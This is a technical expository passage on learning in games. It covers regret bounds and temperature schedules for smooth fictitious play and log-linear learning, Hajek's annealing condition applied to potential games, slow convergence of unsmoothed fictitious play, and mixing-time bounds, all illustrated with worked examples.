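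$$\tau_n=\frac{R}{2\sqrt{n\ln d}},\qquad \text{regret}\le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}}+\frac{R\sqrt{\ln d}}{4n}.$$

No rule can improve on the order of this bound against every opponent. Roughgarden shows this with an opponent who sets each action's reward by a coin flip every round. No player can then expect a payoff above zero, but the best action in hindsight earns about $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$ per round. A player who knows the number of rounds $N$ in advance can reduce the bound by a factor of √2 with a constant learning rate of order $1/\sqrt N$. β then grows in proportion to $n$ again, but the constant of proportionality is small enough that the permanent regret does not worsen the order of the bound over the $N$ rounds.

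These figures are for expected payoffs, given the probabilities the player used. Kwon and Mertikopoulos note that the random differences between actual and expected payoffs average out with probability one.

### Average play in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, bounds on the players' regrets also bound the Nash gap of their average strategies. Let $v$ be the row player's average payoff over the run, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the row and column players' regrets. No row earns more than $v+r_1$ against the column player's average strategy, and no column holds the row player's average strategy below $v-r_2$. The row player therefore gets at least $v-r_2$ when both play their average strategies, and she can gain at most $r_1+r_2$ by deviating. The same bound holds for the column player. Roughgarden states that with β of order $\sqrt t$, a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns needs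 $O(\log(n+m)/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds for a gap of ε.

With the constants above, about $4R^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$. For Game Z, where $R=3$, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 250,000 rounds, and the temperature ends at 0.0036. An exact logit equilibrium of this game achieves the same gap at τ = 0.06. The schedule has to be much colder because its guarantee must hold for each player against every possible opponent, not just one who is also learning. The guarantee covers only averages, and getting the last iterate to converge takes other methods.

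### What changes in continuous time

The speed of cooling is limited only because players move in rounds. Kwon and Mertikopoulos derive the first term of their bound from a continuous-time version of the rule, and the second from the difference between that version and play in rounds. In continuous time, total regret is at most $\ln d$ divided by the learning rate. *A note on continuous-time online learning* (2024) points out that regret therefore vanishes as the rate goes to infinity. Best-responding to past play is thus optimal in continuous time, although it does badly against the alternating opponent in rounds.

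Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, prove something similar for convergence to equilibrium. They study large populations in which no single player matters, and in which $\mu$ records the share using each action, averaged over time. If $F(\mu)$ lists the actions' payoffs and $L_\tau$ is logit choice, the average follows

$$\frac{d\mu}{ds}=L_{\tau(s)}(F(\mu))-\mu .$$

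In potential games, $\mu$ converges to the set of Nash equilibria under any smooth, strictly falling temperature that tends to zero, no matter how fast it falls. This is because the potential minus $\tau(\ln d-H(\mu))$ never falls, and it stops rising only when the Nash gap is zero.

The second case is monotone games, where a shift of players towards some actions never, on balance, raises the payoffs of those actions relative to the ones they left. Examples include road traffic, where a route gets slower as more drivers use it, and symmetric zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors. For monotone games, the theorem requires smooth payoffs and a regulariser with a bounded gradient. The regulariser is the penalty on concentrated strategies, which for logit choice is negative entropy. Its gradient is unbounded because the derivative of $x\ln x$ is $\ln x+1$, which tends to minus infinity as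 a share $x$ approaches zero, so the theorem as stated does not cover logit choice in monotone games.

Fortunately the condition is unnecessary for entropy. Let $G$ be the largest gain available at $\mu$ when entropy counts with weight τ, and let $x$ be the logit choice. The calculation in the proof then gives

$$\frac{dG}{ds}\le -G-\tau D+\left|\frac{d\tau}{ds}\right|\ln d,\qquad D=H(\mu)+\langle\nabla H(\mu),x-\mu\rangle-H(x).$$

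Entropy is concave, so $D$ is never negative, and a large $D$ only makes $G$ fall faster. The argument therefore doesn't need the bounded gradient that Hadikhanloo and colleagues use to make $\tau D$ small. The last term has a finite sum over the whole run because $\tau$ starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero. $G$ and the Nash gap therefore go to zero under logit choice too.

In discrete time, their theorems for fictitious play show that the average approaches the set of logit equilibria at a fixed temperature and the Nash set with no smoothing, in monotone games and in potential games that meet a technical condition. For falling temperatures they work with learning rates instead. If the game is strictly monotone and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-p}$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, the population's current state, and not just its average, converges to the unique equilibrium.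 Where random matching makes payoffs linear in the population shares, this learning rate corresponds to β proportional to $n^{1-p}$, the same range of powers that Faure and Benaïm allow. For games that are monotone but not strictly so, Hadikhanloo and colleagues prove convergence only of the average, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. All these results assume that the population responds to exact payoffs rather than to a sample of opponents' moves.

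### Why the schedule need not be logarithmic

These schedules cool much faster than the logarithmic ones used in simulated annealing, which are slow so that the process can climb out of a poor local optimum. Smooth fictitious play doesn't require such slow cooling because the guarantee is only convergence to some equilibrium, which may be a bad one.

Game P shows how slowly players' preferences change when they respond to the average of a long history. Suppose both players have chosen B in each of the first 1,000 rounds. The row player will not prefer A until A makes up more than a sixth of the column player's record, which takes over 200 consecutive plays of A. The column player will not prefer A until the row player has chosen it over 2,000 times in a row. After 10,000 rounds at (B,B), both figures are ten times as large. Under log-linear learning, a single chance move by the row player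 makes A the column player's better reply, however long the history.

The number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium grows with the length of the run, so play can settle near one even if the temperature stays above zero. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, confirm this for a fixed temperature. In almost all potential games with two actions per player, average play settles near a pure equilibrium with probability one if τ is low enough, and the distance to that equilibrium is smaller for lower τ. Their proof shows that, at low temperatures, logit equilibria near mixed equilibria are unstable and those near pure equilibria are stable. The result does not single out the pure equilibrium with the highest potential, so in Game P the early rounds largely determine whether play settles near (A,A) or (B,B).

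A logarithmic schedule satisfies Faure and Benaïm's condition, but the player loses payoff to randomness she doesn't need. With τ = 1/ln(n + 2), two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the first term of the regret bound alone is still 0.05 after a million rounds, while the whole bound is 0.0009 for $\beta_n=\sqrt n$.

### What play loses at zero temperature

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players of a zero-sum game drop the smoothing, their average play still approaches the set of equilibria. The alternating opponent does not contradict her theorem, because that opponent was not using fictitious play. But convergence can be very slow.

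Robinson's argument bounds the gap after $t$ rounds of a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns by order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, which is almost useless for large games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate was $t^{-1/2}$. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a game with rate $t^{-1/n}$ in 2014, but only by breaking ties in the most harmful way at every step. That game converges at Karlin's rate under a fixed rule for ties, so the slower convergence might have been due only to how ties were broken.

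Fictitious play can converge slowly even without ties. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) constructed a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which the Nash gap falls only like $t^{-1/3}$. The game is built from rock-paper-scissors. When both players start with the same action in rock-paper-scissors, they repeat each action in ever longer runs, beginning with 1 rock, 3 papers, 5 scissors and 7 rocks. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best reply to that record gains 20/900, or about 0.022, and in general the Nash gap is about $2/(3\sqrt t)$. Wang's game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that long spells in one copy undo the progress made in the others.

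*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) shows that no single polynomial rate holds for every game. For every whole number $k\ge2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap falls like $t^{-1/k}$. Both players must start with one particular action. Every best response after that is unique, so the slow rate does not depend on how ties are broken. Each game contains the previous one, and the extra actions repeatedly restore the relative scores inside the old game, so play has to go through another long stretch of it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the construction.

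The table compares this with cooled play, for payoffs between −1 and 1. The third column shows when $t^{-1/k}$ reaches 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the game, so it indicates only the scale. The last column gives the number of rounds guaranteed by the regret bound.

| k | Actions per player | Unsmoothed play, order of rounds | Cooled play, rounds that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 220,000 |
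| 3 | 11 | 10⁶ | 380,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 10⁸ | 480,000 |
| 8 | 76 | 10¹⁶ | 690,000 |

Smoothing may well be a waste of time in the easy game at the top. It protects against slow convergence in harder games, and the loss from using it grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. How slowly unsmoothed play can converge for a given number of actions is still an open question. The exponent in this family shrinks like one over the square root of that number, while Robinson's bound would allow it to shrink like one over the number itself.

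Unsmoothed play can be slow, and its averages may also never settle at a single equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives zero-sum games in which this happens whatever the rule for ties, although the averages do approach the equilibrium set. In potential games, unsmoothed play converges but can again be slow, taking exponentially long in some cases, according to the survey of earlier work in Markakis and Santorinaios's *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

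Markakis and Santorinaios also propose a remedy for zero-sum games that uses no temperature. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average. Their version chooses the weight that minimizes the sum of the two players' possible gains, with a small lower bound on the weight to keep the method from stalling at ties. The gap then falls like $1/t$, the rate of fictitious play in continuous time, although the constant depends on the game and may be large. Choosing the weight requires the whole payoff matrix and both players' averages, so the method is better suited to computing an equilibrium than to play between two players who each act alone.

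## Cooling slowly enough to find the highest-potential equilibrium

Log-linear learning depends only on the last round, so an equilibrium becomes harder to leave over time only because the temperature falls. If it falls slowly enough, play in Game P will still eventually move from (B,B) to (A,A). A theorem about simulated annealing determines exactly which cooling schedules are slow enough.

### Log-linear learning as simulated annealing

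Simulated annealing searches a finite set of states for the one with the lowest cost. At each step it picks a neighbouring state at random. Under the Metropolis rule, it moves there if the cost does not rise, and otherwise moves with probability exp(−rise/T), where T is the temperature. If T is fixed and neighbour choices are symmetric, the long-run probability of each state is proportional to exp(−cost/T) (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992, *Simulated Annealing*).

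Log-linear learning in a potential game has the same structure as simulated annealing. The states are action profiles, two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's action, and the function being minimised is minus the potential. The long-run distribution at a fixed temperature is also the same. No player needs to know the potential, because when she changes her action, her own payoff changes by the same amount as the potential. The players do need a common clock so that they all use the same temperature. The main difference is that a player makes a logit choice among all her actions instead of following the Metropolis rule.

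### Hajek's condition

Take a profile $a$ that does not maximise the potential, and consider all the paths of single-player moves from $a$ to a potential maximiser. The easiest path is the one whose lowest point is highest. The depth of $a$ is the drop from $a$ to that lowest point, and the critical depth $d^*$ is the largest depth of any such profile:

$$d^*=\max_{a}\Bigl[\Phi(a)-\max_{\text{paths}}\ \min_{b\,\in\,\text{path}}\Phi(b)\Bigr].$$

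Depth is the drop in potential from the start of the easiest path to its lowest point. If the potential along that path runs 5, 4, 3, 6, the depth is 2, although no single move lowers the potential by more than 1.

In Game P, (B,B) has potential 2. Play can go from there to (A,A) through (A,B), which has potential 0, or through (B,A), which has potential −6. The path through (A,B) is easier because the potential falls by only 2, so (B,B) has depth 2. A single improving move leads to (A,A) from either (A,B) or (B,A), so both have depth zero and $d^*=2$.

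In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* that, when the temperature falls to zero, the probability of being at an optimum tends to one exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\exp\bigl(-d^*/T(t)\bigr)=\infty .$$

For the schedule $T(t)=c/\ln(1+t)$, the terms are $(1+t)^{-d^*/c}$. Their sum is infinite when $c\ge d^*$ and finite when $c<d^*$. If $d^*=0$, so that play can always reach a maximiser without lowering the potential, every cooling schedule satisfies the condition.

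Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the condition by counting escape attempts. Suppose play is at a poor equilibrium of depth $d^*$, and each attempt to escape at time $t$ succeeds with probability of order $\exp(-d^*/T(t))$. If these probabilities have a finite sum, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that only finitely many attempts succeed, and possibly none. If the sum is infinite, infinitely many succeed. Escapes from the maximiser are rarer, so play ends up there.

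The constants $c$ and $d^*$ also determine how the time a schedule spends at each temperature compares with the time play needs there. Suppose a staircase replaces the logarithmic schedule and holds β at each whole number $k$ for about $e^{ck}$ rounds. The relaxation time is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started, and with a single optimum it is of order $e^{d^*k}$ at that temperature. Each stair then lasts about $e^{(c-d^*)k}$ relaxation times, which grows without limit as $k$ increases if $c>d^*$ and shrinks to zero if $c<d^*$.

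Game P at β = 5 has a relaxation time of about 88,000 rounds. A staircase with $c=3$ holds that temperature for 3.3 million rounds, or 37 relaxation times. With $c=1$ it holds it for only 148 rounds, about 0.2 percent of one relaxation time. In the borderline case $c=2$, each step lasts about a quarter of a relaxation time. The total number of relaxation times grows without bound as the steps continue, so play converges, but slowly.

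### Game P under different constants

From (B,B), the row player gets the turn in half the rounds and then chooses A with probability close to $e^{-2\beta}$, which brings play to (A,B). In the next round, either the column player gets the turn and almost certainly completes the move to (A,A), or the row player gets it again and almost certainly goes back to B. The probability that a successful move from (B,B) to (A,A) starts in a given round is therefore about $\tfrac14e^{-2\beta}$, which is $\tfrac14(1+t)^{-2/c}$ on the logarithmic schedule.

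With $c=2$, β reaches 2 near round 55, 5 near round 22,000 and 10 near round 485 million. The probability of crossing in round $t$ is about $1/(4t)$, so the sum of these probabilities up to round $t$ grows like $\tfrac14\ln t$, and the chance of still being stuck falls only like $t^{-1/4}$. The table shows how the probabilities of the four profiles change from a start at (B,B).

| c | β after 1,000 rounds | Chance of not being at (A,A) after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
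|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.016 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

With $c=1$, more rounds do not help. In about 74 percent of runs neither player ever switches away from B, and in another 12 percent play leaves (B,B) but eventually returns and stays there.

A constant moderately above the critical depth works better here than the smallest one Hajek's theorem allows. Getting the chance of failure down to one percent takes about 240 million rounds with $c=2$ and fewer than 2,000 with $c=3$. When $c$ is well above the critical depth, the distribution of play stays close to the long-run distribution at the current temperature, so the chance of failure is close to the long-run share of (B,B), about $t^{-2/c}$. That share falls more slowly for larger $c$, so raising $c$ too far slows convergence again.

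The theorem guarantees convergence in probability, which allows play to leave the maximiser occasionally for ever. In Game P, leaving (A,A) lowers the column player's payoff by 4, and on her turn she leaves with probability about $(1+t)^{-4/c}$. For $c$ below 4, these probabilities have a finite sum, so after some round play never leaves (A,A) again. For $c$ of 4 or more, departures never stop, but the share of rounds they take up tends to zero.

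Geometric cooling fails Hajek's condition in any game with a positive critical depth. Anily and Federgruen (1987), in *Simulated Annealing Methods with General Acceptance Probabilities*, show that it cannot guarantee that the search ever visits an optimum. These results rule out certainty in the limit, but the risk of failure can still be small. In Game P, the geometric schedule $\tau_t=0.999^t$ leaves play at (B,B) in only about one run in fifty, because the trap is shallow and the schedule passes through the useful temperatures slowly enough for play to escape.

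### Why the condition carries over to logit choice

With two actions per player, the logit probability of a move that loses $x$ is $1/(1+e^{x/\tau})$, which is between half the Metropolis probability and all of it. A factor in this range changes the size of the sum in Hajek's condition, but not whether the sum is infinite.

When a player has more than two actions, the rules also differ because the Metropolis rule measures a loss from her current action, while logit choice measures it from her best reply. With $n$ actions, the logit probability of choosing an action whose payoff is $s$ below the best lies between $e^{-s/\tau}/n$ and $e^{-s/\tau}$. Suppose a player's actions have payoffs 9, 0 and 0, and she is at the second. The Metropolis rule always accepts a proposed move to the third, since her payoff doesn't fall, but under logit choice that move is as unlikely as one from the first action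 to the third, which lowers her payoff by 9.

This does not change the critical depth. The player can move first to her best reply and then to the third action. This detour never takes the potential below the lower of the two profiles it connects, so the easiest path between any two profiles has the same lowest point under both rules. Passing through the best reply also adds no new trap, since the definition of $d^*$ already includes the depth of that profile.

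A proof for logit choice also needs a theorem that is not tied to the Metropolis rule. Tsitsiklis (1989) proved one in *Markov Chains with Rare Transitions and Simulated Annealing*, which works out the convergent cooling schedules from the orders of magnitude of the transition probabilities alone. Hajek's method also extends to other rules. Fukushima-Kimura, Kawamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Aspects of the Digital Annealer's Simulated Annealing Algorithm*, apply it to a Fujitsu chip that tests every single change at once and then carries out one of those that passed. They obtain Hajek's condition with the same depth, even though the long-run distribution at a fixed temperature is no longer proportional to exp(−cost/T). They add that the shared condition does not show which algorithm is faster.

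### Markov chains with falling noise

A more general approach starts from any process with rare mistakes. In *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, Menon and Baras consider a Markov chain in which each transition has probability of order $\varepsilon^{r}$, where ε is the noise level and $r$, the resistance, is zero for moves that remain possible without noise. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps. Without noise, the chain ends up in one of several recurrence classes, which are sets of states it cannot leave. For each class, Menon and Baras find the state from which the class is hardest to reach and record the resistance of the easiest path from that state. The smallest of these resistances is κ.

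If the noise falls steadily to zero and

$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t^{\kappa}=\infty ,$$

the chain forgets its starting state. Logit choice fits this setting with $\varepsilon=e^{-1/\tau}$, so the condition becomes $\sum_t e^{-\kappa/\tau_t}=\infty$, which has the same form as Hajek's. In Game P the recurrence classes are the two pure equilibria. Reaching (A,A) from (B,B) has resistance 2, the reverse has resistance 4, and κ is 2.

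In other games κ can be larger than the critical depth, because resistances add up along a path. If the potential on the only route to the maximiser runs 5, 3, 4, 2, 6, the two drops of 2 add up to κ = 4, while the critical depth is 5 − 2 = 3. Hajek's condition is met for any $c\ge3$, but Menon and Baras's theorem guarantees convergence only for $c\ge4$.

Even after play has forgotten its starting point, its distribution could keep drifting. Menon and Baras rule this out for chains whose transition probabilities are finite sums of powers of ε. Logit probabilities such as $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ do not have this form, but for log-linear learning we can rule out drift using the formula for the long-run distribution $\mu$. By a classical theorem that Menon and Baras quote, a chain that forgets its start converges if the total change in $\mu$ over the whole run is finite. As β rises,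 the probability of a profile under $\mu$ grows while its potential exceeds the average potential under $\mu$, and shrinks once its potential is below that average. The average never falls, so each probability changes direction at most once and moves by at most 2 in total. Play therefore converges in distribution to an even split among the potential maximisers.

*Log-linear learning* (Tatarenko, 2014) studies the learning rule directly and gives a way of increasing β with the number of rounds so that play converges in probability to the set of potential maximisers. Earlier results held β fixed as the number of rounds grew, which leaves some probability on other profiles for ever. Maddux and colleagues credit Tatarenko's later book, *Game-Theoretic Learning and Distributed Optimization in Memoryless Multi-Agent Systems*, with an asymptotic rate for this convergence. An asymptotic rate describes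 how fast the error shrinks in long runs, but not how long a run must be for the rate to apply. In Game P the rate is $t^{-1/4}$ at $c=2$ and $t^{-2/c}$ for larger $c$.

Tatarenko's result also covers continuous action sets, where a player draws her action from a density proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$. Convergence is slower there because there is no gap between the best profile and the next best. Near a smooth interior maximum, the long-run density is approximately normal, and the average potential falls short of its maximum by about $\tau/2$ for each dimension of the action profile. On a logarithmic schedule, the shortfall therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. With two players who each choose one number and $c=2$, the shortfall is still about 0.14 after a million rounds.

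### When the critical depth is unknown

The critical depth $d^*$ of a small game is easy to compute by adding the profiles one at a time, from the highest potential to the lowest, and linking each to the neighbours already present. When a group of linked profiles first joins the group that contains a maximiser, we take the highest potential in the joining group and subtract the potential of the profile that linked the two. The critical depth is the largest of these differences. In Game P, (A,A) and (B,B) come first and are not neighbours. Adding (A,B), with potential 0, links them, and the difference is 2 − 0 = 2. Listing every profile also reveals the potential maximiser, so this method is mainly useful for testing schedules.

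In larger games a bound has to do. The critical depth cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest potentials, so on Maddux and colleagues' scale, where the potential lies between 0 and 1, $c=1$ is always enough. A bound can also come from the payoffs alone. Let $L$ be the most that any player's payoff can change when she alone switches action. Move the $N$ players one by one from their current actions to those of a potential maximiser. After $k$ moves the potential has dropped by at most $kL$. It is also at most $(N-k)L$ below the maximum, which is at least as high as the starting point. Hence

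$$d^*\le\lfloor N/2\rfloor\,L .$$

Anily and Federgruen's general condition is cruder. Its bound is the largest loss in a single step multiplied by the number of steps within which the search can reach an optimum from any starting point. For Game P, the three bounds are 10, 10 and 20, while the true value is 2.

Overestimating $c$ is safe in the limit but makes cooling much slower. The schedule reaches a given β after about $e^{c\beta}$ rounds, so doubling $c$ squares the number of rounds. In Game P, the long-run chance of not being at (A,A) is one percent at β = 2.3. The schedule reaches that β after about 1,000 rounds with $c=3$, 10 billion with $c=10$ and $10^{20}$ with $c=20$.

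The bounds get worse as the number of players grows, even when the critical depth stays the same. Suppose 20 players play ten separate copies of Game P side by side, with the ten potentials added together. The critical depth is still 2, because play can repair one copy at a time, but the range of the potential is now 100. For all ten copies to be at (A,A) with probability 0.99, β must be about 3.45. The schedule reaches that value after about 30,000 rounds with $c=3$ and after about $10^{150}$ with $c=100$. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a similar example by Hajek, in which annealing at a well-chosen temperature solves many independent copies of a problem in polynomial time. The critical depth also doesn't account for the number of ways out of a trap. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that many unlikely exits can together make escape likely.

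The schedule $\tau_t=s/\sqrt{\ln(1+t)}$ also avoids the need to choose $c$. It satisfies Hajek's condition for every critical depth $d^*$ and every $s>0$, because $\exp(-d^*\sqrt{\ln t}/s)$ is eventually larger than $1/t$. But this takes about $\exp(d^{*2}/s^2)$ rounds, and doubling β requires raising the number of rounds to the fourth power.

Even with the right constant, Hajek's theorem gives little help in deciding how long to run the process. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the constants in such convergence rates are often larger than the number of states, so the theory cannot show that annealing is faster than checking every state. Someone who uses log-linear learning to compute an equilibrium can record the best profile visited, so the final one need not be good, but players who see only their own payoffs cannot tell which profile that is.

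### Simultaneous moves and restricted actions

The argument so far assumes that one player moves at a time and can choose any of her actions. Simultaneous moves can create traps that are not equilibria. Suppose both players in Game P revise in every round. At (A,B), the row player's best reply is B and the column player's is A, so play jumps to (B,A), where both want to switch back. At low temperature, play alternates between these two profiles until one player switches and the other doesn't. The most likely such mistake is for the row player to stay at A, giving up a payoff of 2, so the cycle is about as hard to leave as (B,B). In other games the problem never goes away. In Penna's load-balancing example, simultaneous moves can keep even the worst profiles in play as the noise vanishes.

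Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, find variants that still select only potential maximisers as the temperature goes to zero. In their synchronous version, each player decides independently whether to revise. Joint moves must be rare, which players can ensure by revising with a probability that falls like $e^{-m/\tau}$ for a large enough $m$. Two players then move together about as seldom as one player makes a serious mistake. This is slow because moves by one player alone also become rarer by the factor $e^{-m/\tau}$, which raises the smallest safe constant in the logarithmic schedule from $d^*$ to $d^*+m$.

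A player's available actions may be restricted, as when a robot can move only to an adjacent position. *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010) illustrates the problem with a game in which both players receive the payoff shown. The column player can move between L and M and between M and R, but not directly between L and R.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

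The potential maximiser is (D,L). To get there from (U,R), the column player must first give up 9 to move to M. At M she compares L, M and R, and since R gives her a payoff of 9, she must in effect give up another 9 to choose L, for a total resistance of 18. The reverse path has a resistance of only 10, the row player's loss from leaving D, because the moves from L to M and from M to R add none. Logit choice with restricted actions therefore selects (U,R). The detour through the best reply, which made logit choice equivalent to the Metropolis rule, does not work here because the column player cannot move directly from R to L.

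Binary log-linear learning solves this problem. The selected player draws one permitted alternative at random and makes a logit choice between it and her current action. At M she may now compare M with L alone, and since both give her a payoff of 0, the move has zero resistance. The path from (U,R) to (D,L) then has a resistance of 9, compared with 10 for the return path, so play selects (D,L), the potential maximiser. Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018), in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, state the two conditions under which this works in every potential game: a player can reach any of her actions from any other through permitted moves, and she can reverse every permitted move. Their variant combines binary choice with simultaneous revision by a group of players.

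Marden and Shamma also have a version for players who cannot evaluate an action without playing it. Each player keeps a baseline action and the payoff it earned. With a small probability she tries a random action, then uses the logit rule to choose between the two actions, based on their payoffs, for her next baseline.

### Games without a potential

Which equilibrium logit play selects depends on the game having an exact potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, prove that logit play still converges to the set of Nash equilibria when a single function only shares the same best replies as the players' payoffs. Without an exact potential, however, it can fail to select that function's maximiser.

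Game P shows how easily this happens. Dividing only the column player's payoffs by 4 preserves every best reply, and so both pure equilibria, but destroys the exact potential. The column player now loses only 1 by leaving (A,A), while either player loses 2 by leaving (B,B). Slow cooling then leads to (B,B), as it would with the original payoffs if the column player's temperature were four times the row player's.

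Menon and Baras study a rule that does not require a potential function, but it is designed to find the highest total payoff instead of an equilibrium. Each player is either content or discontent.

1. A content player repeats her last action, except that with probability $\varepsilon^k$ she tries another. The exponent $k$ must exceed the number of players. A discontent player chooses uniformly at random.
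2. If a content player's action and payoff are the same as in the previous round, she stays content.
3. Otherwise she becomes or remains content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is her new payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Low payoffs therefore tend to leave players discontent and searching.

They prove that the probability of playing a profile with the highest total payoff tends to one if $\sum_t\varepsilon_t^{k}=\infty$ and the game is sufficiently connected, meaning that every group of players can always affect the payoff of someone outside it. The fastest power law for which the sum diverges is $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/k}$, under which a content player experiments with probability $1/t$. With ten players, ε is still above 0.25 after a million rounds.

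Menon and Baras test the rule on a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff but is not an equilibrium. Their run with $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ reaches mutual cooperation. With two players, $k$ must be greater than 2, so $\sum_t t^{-k/2}$ is finite and this schedule cools too fast for their theorem to apply.

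## How low temperature slows play, and what to do with a fixed number of rounds

Hajek's theorem concerns infinitely long runs. Someone limited to 10,000 rounds also needs to know how long play takes to settle at each temperature. Play is slow at low temperatures because players leave an equilibrium only by making mistakes, which become exponentially rarer as β rises.

In Game P, play starting at (B,B) takes about $4(1+e^{2\beta})$ rounds on average to reach (A,A). That is about 34 rounds at β = 1 and 1,620 at β = 3.

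In a potential game with two players and two actions each, the relaxation time is exactly $2/(1-\rho)$, where ρ is the size of the correlation between the two players' actions in long-run play. Each round redraws one player's action given the other's, so when the correlation is high, the redraw rarely changes the action. In Game P, the correlation rises from 0.930 at β = 1 to 0.9988 at β = 3, and the relaxation time rises from about 29 rounds to about 1,613.

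### Bounds on the mixing time

The usual convention for the mixing time counts rounds until, from the worst start, no set of profiles has a probability more than 1/4 away from its long-run value. For a potential game with $N$ players, at most $m$ actions each and a difference $D$ between the highest and lowest potential, Auletta and colleagues prove that

$$t_{\text{mix}}\le 2mN\,e^{\beta D}\,(\ln 4+\beta D+N\ln m).$$

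This bound holds at every temperature but can be very loose. For Game P at β = 1, it gives 2.3 million rounds, while the true figure is about 35. The bound uses the full range of the potential, which is 10, although the critical depth is only 2.

At low temperatures they replace $D$ with a smaller number ζ, the largest drop in potential that play must accept on the easiest path from any profile to another that is at least as good. The mixing time then grows like $e^{\beta\zeta}$, and they prove a matching lower bound. If only one profile maximises the potential, ζ is the critical depth. With several maximisers ζ can be larger, because mixing also requires enough time to move between them, which is unnecessary if any maximiser will do.

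The lower bound comes from a bottleneck argument. For any set of profiles that holds at most half of the long-run probability, the mixing time is at least a constant divided by the chance per round that long-run play inside the set leaves it. Auletta and colleagues also use this argument to construct games in which each single move changes the potential only a little but the mixing time still grows like $e^{\beta D}$, so many small losses in a row can be as hard to get through as one large loss.

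Play at very high temperature mixes in order $N\ln N$ rounds if β is below $1/(N\delta)$ by a constant factor, where δ is the largest change in potential from a single move. In Game P this means β below 0.05. At that value play is at (A,A) only 30 percent of the time, so this fast range is of little use for finding the maximiser.

In some games, the mixing time stays bounded as the temperature falls. If every player has a dominant action (a best reply whatever the others do), the mixing time is at most of order $m^N N\ln N$ for every β, even without a potential. A player on her turn chooses her dominant action with probability at least $1/m$, so the probability that everyone has done so within about $2N\ln N$ rounds is of order $m^{-N}$, however low the temperature.

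That limit can still be large. Auletta and colleagues give an example in which every player gets 0 if all choose one particular action and −1 otherwise. A player's choice affects the payoff only when all the others have already chosen that action. With ten players and two actions, play at low temperature needs at least 256 rounds to mix, and this number roughly doubles with each extra player.

The speed of convergence also depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose players choose between two actions, and every linked pair adds δ to the potential when both choose the same one. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, a switch from one common action to the other can start with a single player and spread from neighbour to neighbour. During the switch, only the two links at the ends of the switched stretch are mismatched, so the potential drops by 2δ for any number of players. The mixing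 time is at most of order $e^{2\delta\beta}N\ln N$.

On a clique, where every pair is linked, half the players must switch before the rest want to follow. With ten players, the potential has fallen by 25δ by that point. At δβ = 1, the exponential factor is about 7 on the ring and $7\times10^{10}$ on the clique. For a general network, Auletta and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the cutwidth. If the players are placed in a line, some number of links passes over each gap between consecutive players. The cutwidth is the largest of these numbers, for the ordering that makes it smallest.

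### Play that looks settled but is not

At β = 4, a run of Game P that starts at (B,B) stays there for about 6,000 rounds on average before either player chooses anything else. Over any shorter stretch, play appears to have converged, even though (B,B) has only 0.03 percent of the long-run probability.

*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) formalises this behaviour by defining a distribution over profiles as metastable, with error ε for $T$ rounds, if play that starts from it stays within ε of it for that long. The pseudo-mixing time is the number of rounds play needs to come close to such a distribution from a given start. In two-player coordination games, play reaches a metastable distribution within order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds at any temperature, then stays near it for a fraction ε of the mixing time. Colder play therefore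 settles just as quickly, but the distribution it settles near becomes a poorer guide to long-run play.

On a ring with two equally good actions, the metastable distribution depends on the players' starting actions. It mixes the two profiles in which everyone plays the same action, and the weight on each is nearly equal to the share of players who started with that action. If 70 of 100 players start with the first action, then once play reaches this distribution, the chance that everyone is playing the first action stays close to 0.7 for a very long time.

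Play can also take a long time to mix even when players change actions often, so frequent changes are not evidence that it has mixed. Auletta and colleagues study a game in which players gain only if all of them choose the same action. When players are far from agreement, no single change of action affects anyone's payoff, so they keep changing freely. At low temperature, 20 players with two actions need roughly 500,000 rounds to reach agreement by chance.

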